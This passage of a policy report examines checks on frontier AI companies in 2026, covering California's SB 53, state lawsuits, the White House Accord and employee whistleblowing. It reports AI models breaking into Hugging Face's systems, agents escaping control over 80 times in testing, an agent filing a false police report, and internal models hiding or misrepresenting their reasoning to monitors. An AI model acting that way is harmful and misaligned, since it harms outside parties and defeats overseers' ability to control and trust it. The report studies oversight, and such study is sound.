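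OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. Its interpretation may have been sincere, but it published the explanation in the safety report that accompanied the model. A company should expect suspicion when it interprets an unclear rule in its own favour just as the rule becomes inconvenient. OpenAI could have clarified the wording before the release.

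The simpler September complaint concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model on four kinds of risk, including loss of human control, and to assign the model a tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the safety documents for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, mentioned no tiers.

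OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described its older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices matched the law. This response doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the older framework, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, but outsiders would have no way to know.

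In February, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Neither complaint has led to a public ruling yet. In September, state lawmakers told Mission Local it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law.

### An attack outside the law

SB 53 also did not cover the most serious known incident of its first year, the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack triggered none of the law's disclosure rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

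Amendments to the bill probably contributed to this gap. According to a California Legislature analysis, they limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, exempted risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local that SB 1047, his broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

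OpenAI had opposed both bills. In August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, but only for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

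Officials have so far relied on older laws. In August attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI saying it might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers breaches of other laws, so SB 53 may still become part of the case.

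The conduct Bonta alleges resembles what SB 53 forbids. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

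OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared "to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. But the figure of 80 incidents shows what a public official can learn with subpoenas, which neither campaigners nor METR can issue.

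Four days before Bonta's suit, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports of many similar incidents, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, a much larger demand than asking a company to follow its own policy.

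### Three state laws

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's general approach, but neither has taken effect.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using at least 10^26 computing operations | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
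| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | Duties similar to those in the other two states, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The table lists California's main rules for large companies, with their scope as described in Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but it can miss a dangerous model that a company trained efficiently.

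California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips. New York will require a report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A shorter deadline gives officials a better chance to limit the damage, though early reports will contain more mistakes. Neither deadline would apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face if the state's law doesn't count it as an incident.

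The fines are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, as O'Melveny explains, and New York's maximum for a first violation is the same. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. A finding that a company broke the law could hurt it more than the fine, particularly if it sells shares to the public or wants government contracts. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that SB 53, unlike the vetoed bill, does not make developers liable for harm their models cause.

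These laws also give companies a reason to promise less. SaferAI gives detailed frameworks high scores, but the state can fine a company for breaking any firm promise in its framework. Companies can still revise their frameworks, so the safest legal strategy may be to replace "we will" with "we may". An attorney general could do little about that change unless the framework no longer met the law's minimum requirements.

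Illinois's audits could solve part of this problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), no other state had required yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The Midas Project had to infer from published documents whether OpenAI had assigned its risk tiers, but an auditor could ask for the records. Still, the public will learn little from an audit if the results stay private, as they did at AstraZeneca.

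California's rules may influence other states before any court has tested them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that how the state applies SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became an Anthropic executive in August, also contributed to the report.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

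The Accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. The order of the deadlines is less sensible. Companies must choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they could pick firms that suit their existing practices and then press for standards those practices already meet. The standards may need to require much more than the six companies' frameworks do. Those frameworks, including that of xAI (now part of SpaceX), scored between 16 and 34 percent in SaferAI's evaluation.

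The industry also plans to create a standards body, where specialists could update technical rules faster than a legislature can. But if the companies pay for the body and choose its leaders, it will have the same weakness as the ethics boards at Google and Axon. It would need the right to publish findings against a company that pays for it.

None of these newer arrangements has been tested. The Accord's first deadline is weeks away, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. SB 53 is in force, and outsiders have accused a company of violating it, but neither a court nor the attorney general has publicly decided what counts as a violation.

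Published promises and SB 53 both meet the first of the four conditions for a working arrangement reasonably well, because they give outsiders something specific to compare with a company's conduct. Neither is known to have changed a decision that a company had a commercial reason to keep. SB 53 should survive pressure better than a promise because a company can't repeal it, but a company can still weaken the framework that the law enforces. Outsiders can verify that a document is late or that a risk tier is missing, but usually not what the company did instead.

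| Question | Voluntary public promises | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the overseers? | Nobody. Researchers, campaigners and journalists choose what to check. | California pays the attorney general's office, which enforces the law, and the emergency services office, which receives reports. |
| What may they see? | Only what companies publish or tell them. | Published frameworks, incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use. |
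| What can they stop? | Nothing. | The law provides for fines, not for approval of releases. |
| May they publish? | Yes, freely. | The emergency services office must begin publishing anonymised yearly reports on incidents by January 2027. |
| Who can change or end the arrangement? | The companies. | The legislature controls the law, but each company can revise its own framework. |
| What did it change in fact? | Google disclosed more about who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, five months after its release. | OpenAI published a framework to comply. No fine or change to a release is publicly known. |

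## Staff as a check: interviews across companies and disputes at Google and OpenAI

Employees often see a problem before a board, an evaluator or a regulator does. Only people inside OpenAI, for example, know whether it assigned the risk tiers missing from its safety documents, and the public learned of the GPT-4 test in India because Daniel Kokotajlo talked about it after leaving the company. But employees can rarely stop a project themselves, and they may lose their job or a great deal of money if they tell outsiders about a problem.

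### Interviews across companies

Three studies asked people who work on AI ethics in companies what happens to their advice. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studied "ethics owners", employees responsible for ethics across a company's teams. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) looked at how a company's structure helps or hinders such work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examined why published principles often fail to change products.

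Two later works help show whether matters have improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research since 2019. *I Don't Think RAI* (responsible AI) *Applies to My Model* (2025) draws partly on meetings that researchers observed inside one organisation.

| Study | Who or what it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people at well-known companies with large offices in California | Interviews and fieldwork, including meetings of ethics owners |
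| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations, 21 of them in the United States | Interviews in late 2019, mostly of 60 to 90 minutes, and a later workshop |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies | Interviews of 30 to 70 minutes and about 40 hours at talks and conferences |
| *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* | One technology organisation | Observation of 11 meetings and four working sessions in 2023, plus interviews |
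| Deng and colleagues | 161 studies published up to August 2025 | Literature review |

### Responsibility without authority

Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that most product teams were friendly, but that they themselves had no authority to require changes before a launch and had to rely on persuasion. One, whom the researchers call Dave, tried to find out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. Another, Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. These tactics sometimes worked, but the outcome depended on who was on the team.

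In the study by Rakova and colleagues, 11 of the 26 interviewees volunteered their time for this work, which was not in their job descriptions, and 14 worked alone. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. Some staff had little power of their own, so they tried to get managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

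Siva, a director at a large technology company, partly confirmed this account. He told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because the company was well managed and fairness issues rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

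### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Launch deadlines left little time for the ethics workers' advice. Teams often consulted them only after training a model, when a serious objection would mean missing the launch date. A former employee of one large company recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Ethics workers had better experiences when teams consulted them while still designing the product.

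Companies also rewarded results that ethics work could not easily produce. An ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that the industry judged employees on revenue, launches and clicks. James, an intern interviewed by Ali and colleagues, had the job of finding evidence that a platform would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, but he never saw evidence that strong. Under such a rule, the feature stays by default because only the ethics team has to prove its case.

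Frequent reorganisations made persuasion even harder. James had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. When a company moves people around, an ethics worker loses the allies who used to listen. Microsoft's cuts to its ethics and society team are an extreme example.

Metcalf and colleagues feared that companies would absorb ethics into their existing beliefs. Their summary names meritocracy, faith in technological solutions and faith in markets. An ethics owner who has to present every concern as a technical problem or a business risk may stop raising concerns that are neither.

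### What has improved since 2019

Companies have since made this work more professional. Deng and colleagues found more dedicated jobs, wider use of fairness-testing tools, and some employees whose performance targets include documenting how models behave. But more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Startups struggle more than large companies because they are under pressure to survive and have few specialists.

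*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* began as a plan to improve one organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but it found that resistance among the people who were supposed to use them was a more pressing problem. The remark in the title resembles the AstraZeneca manager's claim that his team was "not doing any AI projects", and better forms would not have helped much in either case.

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an assessment early in development, which sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. Most of these interviewees liked the process. At Rakova and colleagues' workshop, several groups wanted to go further and give staff and committees a veto that nobody could overrule. They were describing what they hoped for in the future, and the interviews give little sign that ethics workers had such power.

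### How far to trust the interviews

All three interview studies used small samples of people who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the results either way. Frustrated employees may be more willing to talk, but the people with the worst stories may be barred by contract from telling them.

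The review by Deng and colleagues does not solve this problem. The interview studies it covers averaged 27 participants, about 80 percent of the papers included people from the United States, and only two papers reported controlled experiments. Many researchers have put similar questions to similar people, so the figure of 120 studies doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect responsible AI. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review.

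The interviews are good evidence that these obstacles exist at many companies, especially since researchers with ties to Google, Microsoft and Accenture reported findings that reflect badly on the industry. The interviews can't show how common the obstacles are, and they provide less evidence about staff who handle the most capable models, because most participants worked on ordinary products.

### Google and the paper on language models

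In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with four Google colleagues and several outsiders, including the linguist Emily Bender. The paper described the risks of training ever larger language models on vast amounts of text, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), which based its report on a draft. Google's business depended on such models.

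Google requires internal approval before its researchers submit a paper. Gebru's team applied for approval on 7 October and got it the next day, according to Vice. In November a senior manager told her to withdraw the paper by the 27th. Gebru described what followed in an email to colleagues, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Her manager could read her a confidential document of criticisms but could not say who had written it. She wrote a detailed reply, and Google repeated the order to withdraw.

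Gebru then offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. She said she would otherwise leave on a date to be agreed. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, telling them to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference. On 2 December Google ended her employment immediately.

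Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, told staff that Gebru had resigned, but she said Google had fired her. The two accounts mostly agree on the events, though hers is more accurate. She had offered to negotiate a departure, but Google chose the date and reportedly objected to her email as "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Her manager did not know of any resignation, according to Vice.

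Dean also defended the review, writing that the team had given one day's notice instead of the required two weeks and that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied with internal data showing that 41 percent of approvals came after the paper's deadline, so Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule. Dean's scientific criticisms may have been fair, but reviewers who think a paper has left out relevant work usually ask the researchers to add it. Google instead ordered a withdrawal and gave the researchers no chance to argue with the reviewers.

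### What Google changed

Google had already tightened its control over research that year. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) described a "sensitive topics" review that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis. In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to portray its technology negatively. Three employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy began in June.

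MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition condemning Gebru's dismissal. Google did not take her back. In January it put Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, on leave, and in February dismissed her, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents. Two more employees resigned over Gebru's departure, according to CNN Business' *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits*. Dean admitted that Google should have handled Gebru's case "with more sensitivity".

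Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021) described a recording of a staff meeting at which research executives promised new review procedures before July. Teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess projects for risk, according to another version of the story. Clearer procedures would have helped Gebru understand the objections to her paper, but none of the reported changes gave researchers a right to publish over executives' objections.

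The paper appeared in March 2021 anyway, because Bender and another co-author did not work for Google and did not need its permission. Google's review failed to suppress the criticism and made it famous. It also led to the departure of both leaders of a team the company employed to find such problems.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

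Such an agreement is hard to expose because the people who know about it have promised not to mention it. Kokotajlo was free to talk about it because he had refused to sign when he resigned that spring, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. On 22 May Piper published company documents, signed by Altman, that included the power to take back vested equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it made it harder to blame junior staff. A day later OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual. It also removed the promise from its standard exit papers.

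Less than two weeks later, on 4 June, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risks or punish people for it;
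- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, while protecting trade secrets;
- not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they focus on illegal conduct and many dangerous uses of AI were still legal. The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could misjudge a risk and reveal something that helps a competitor or a criminal. But without it, a company that ignores an internal warning can also stop anyone else from hearing it.

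### What protects staff now

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took up part of this argument, citing the letter and discussing how a law could protect whistleblowers. It noted that existing protections were generally weaker for private-sector employees than for public-sector ones, although private companies build most frontier models.

SB 53 bars developers of the most capable models from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a danger. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk or has broken SB 53. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform their directors every quarter.

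Most whistleblower laws protect everyone in an organisation, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, but SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of suspected illegal conduct. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists, so it would not have covered Kokotajlo's account of the India test. Gebru's concerns about bias would probably not have met its threshold for a catastrophe.

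Companies' policies for staff who raise concerns vary. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's safety framework 25 percent for its "speak-up culture". In the framework, OpenAI invites any employee to use its Raising Concerns Policy and promises an investigation, but the framework does not itself guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. Anthropic promises an anonymous channel and no retaliation in its safety policy.

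*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may also hold back from outside reviewers because of confidentiality agreements, or because their answers could make the company liable in court. It suggests anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear instructions about what staff may share. Such instructions matter for METR, which relied partly on interviews with Anthropic staff.

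No employee is publicly known to have used SB 53's protections. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised yearly summaries of whistleblowers' reports, which should at least show whether anyone has come forward. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 made their complaints in an open letter.

Evidence from other industries suggests that formal protection is only part of what staff need. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, none chosen for a connection with AI. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. Half made their first report outside their organisation, and over 80 percent made their last report outside it. The sample includes only famous people whose reports succeeded, so outcomes for whistleblowers in general may be worse. Beri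 and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty, perhaps 10 to 30 percent, as American financial regulators do. SB 53 offers no such reward, and its fines are too small for a share to compensate many OpenAI employees for losing their equity.

### Doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

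The sources were anonymous, and some worked outside the two companies, so the article can't show how many employees share these doubts. But neither company denied them in its quoted reply. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. An effective check should lead companies to accept such delays, but there is no evidence that employees' objections caused this one.

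Researchers also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. This could weaken staff as a check, because even with better legal protection, employees can warn others only about what they can see.

### When staff knowledge changes a decision

According to the interviews, staff have the most influence before anyone has promised a launch date. Microsoft's refusal to supply face recognition for traffic stops fits this pattern. Objections also carry more weight if a manager can treat them as a legal risk or a flaw in the product. This puts some safety concerns at a disadvantage, because a model can be legal and work well but still be dangerous.

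Documents help once a dispute becomes public. OpenAI's signed papers showed clearly what its contracts allowed, and the company gave way within a week. Outsiders found it much harder to judge whether Gebru's paper had omitted important research. OpenAI also gave up no product or sales by conceding. A company would lose far more by holding back a major model, and a leaked memo might not be enough to make it do so.

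The number of employees who protest does not alone explain whether they succeed. About 2,300 Google employees signed the 2019 petition before the company closed its ethics council, but a larger number failed to get Gebru her job back. In 2023, OpenAI's employees restored Altman by threatening to leave together for jobs at Microsoft. Staff can put real pressure on a company when they are hard to replace and have somewhere else to go. They may use that pressure to protect their own pay or a popular leader as readily as to protect the public, and employees are not known to have stopped any release by threatening to resign.

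Staff meet the first of the four conditions for a working arrangement better than most overseers, because they find problems that nobody else can see. Their record on the second is weak. OpenAI gave up a contract term that had shielded it from criticism, but neither dispute changed a decision about a model. The record on the third is mixed, since Google removed both leaders of its Ethical AI team, while OpenAI's former employees kept the freedom they had won to criticize the company. On the fourth, outsiders can verify much of both disputes from the published emails and contracts, but not the doubts that Mills reported.

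| Question | Google's Ethical AI researchers, 2020 | OpenAI's staff, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the overseers? | Google employed them. | OpenAI employs them, and many own a stake in the company. |
| What may they see? | Their own research and much internal information, but not the names of the paper's reviewers. | Internal models, tests and plans, as far as their jobs allow. |
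| What can they stop? | Nothing. | Safety teams can pause individual training runs. Other staff can object or leave. |
| May they publish? | Only with Google's approval. Co-authors elsewhere did not need it. | Former staff may criticise the company but must keep its secrets. SB 53 protects some reports to officials. |
| Who can change or end the arrangement? | Google, which dismissed both of the team's leaders. | OpenAI can dismiss staff, but the law limits retaliation against some who report risks. |
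| What did it change in fact? | Google promised new procedures for reviewing research. The disputed paper appeared anyway. | OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism by former staff. No known release stopped because of staff objections. |
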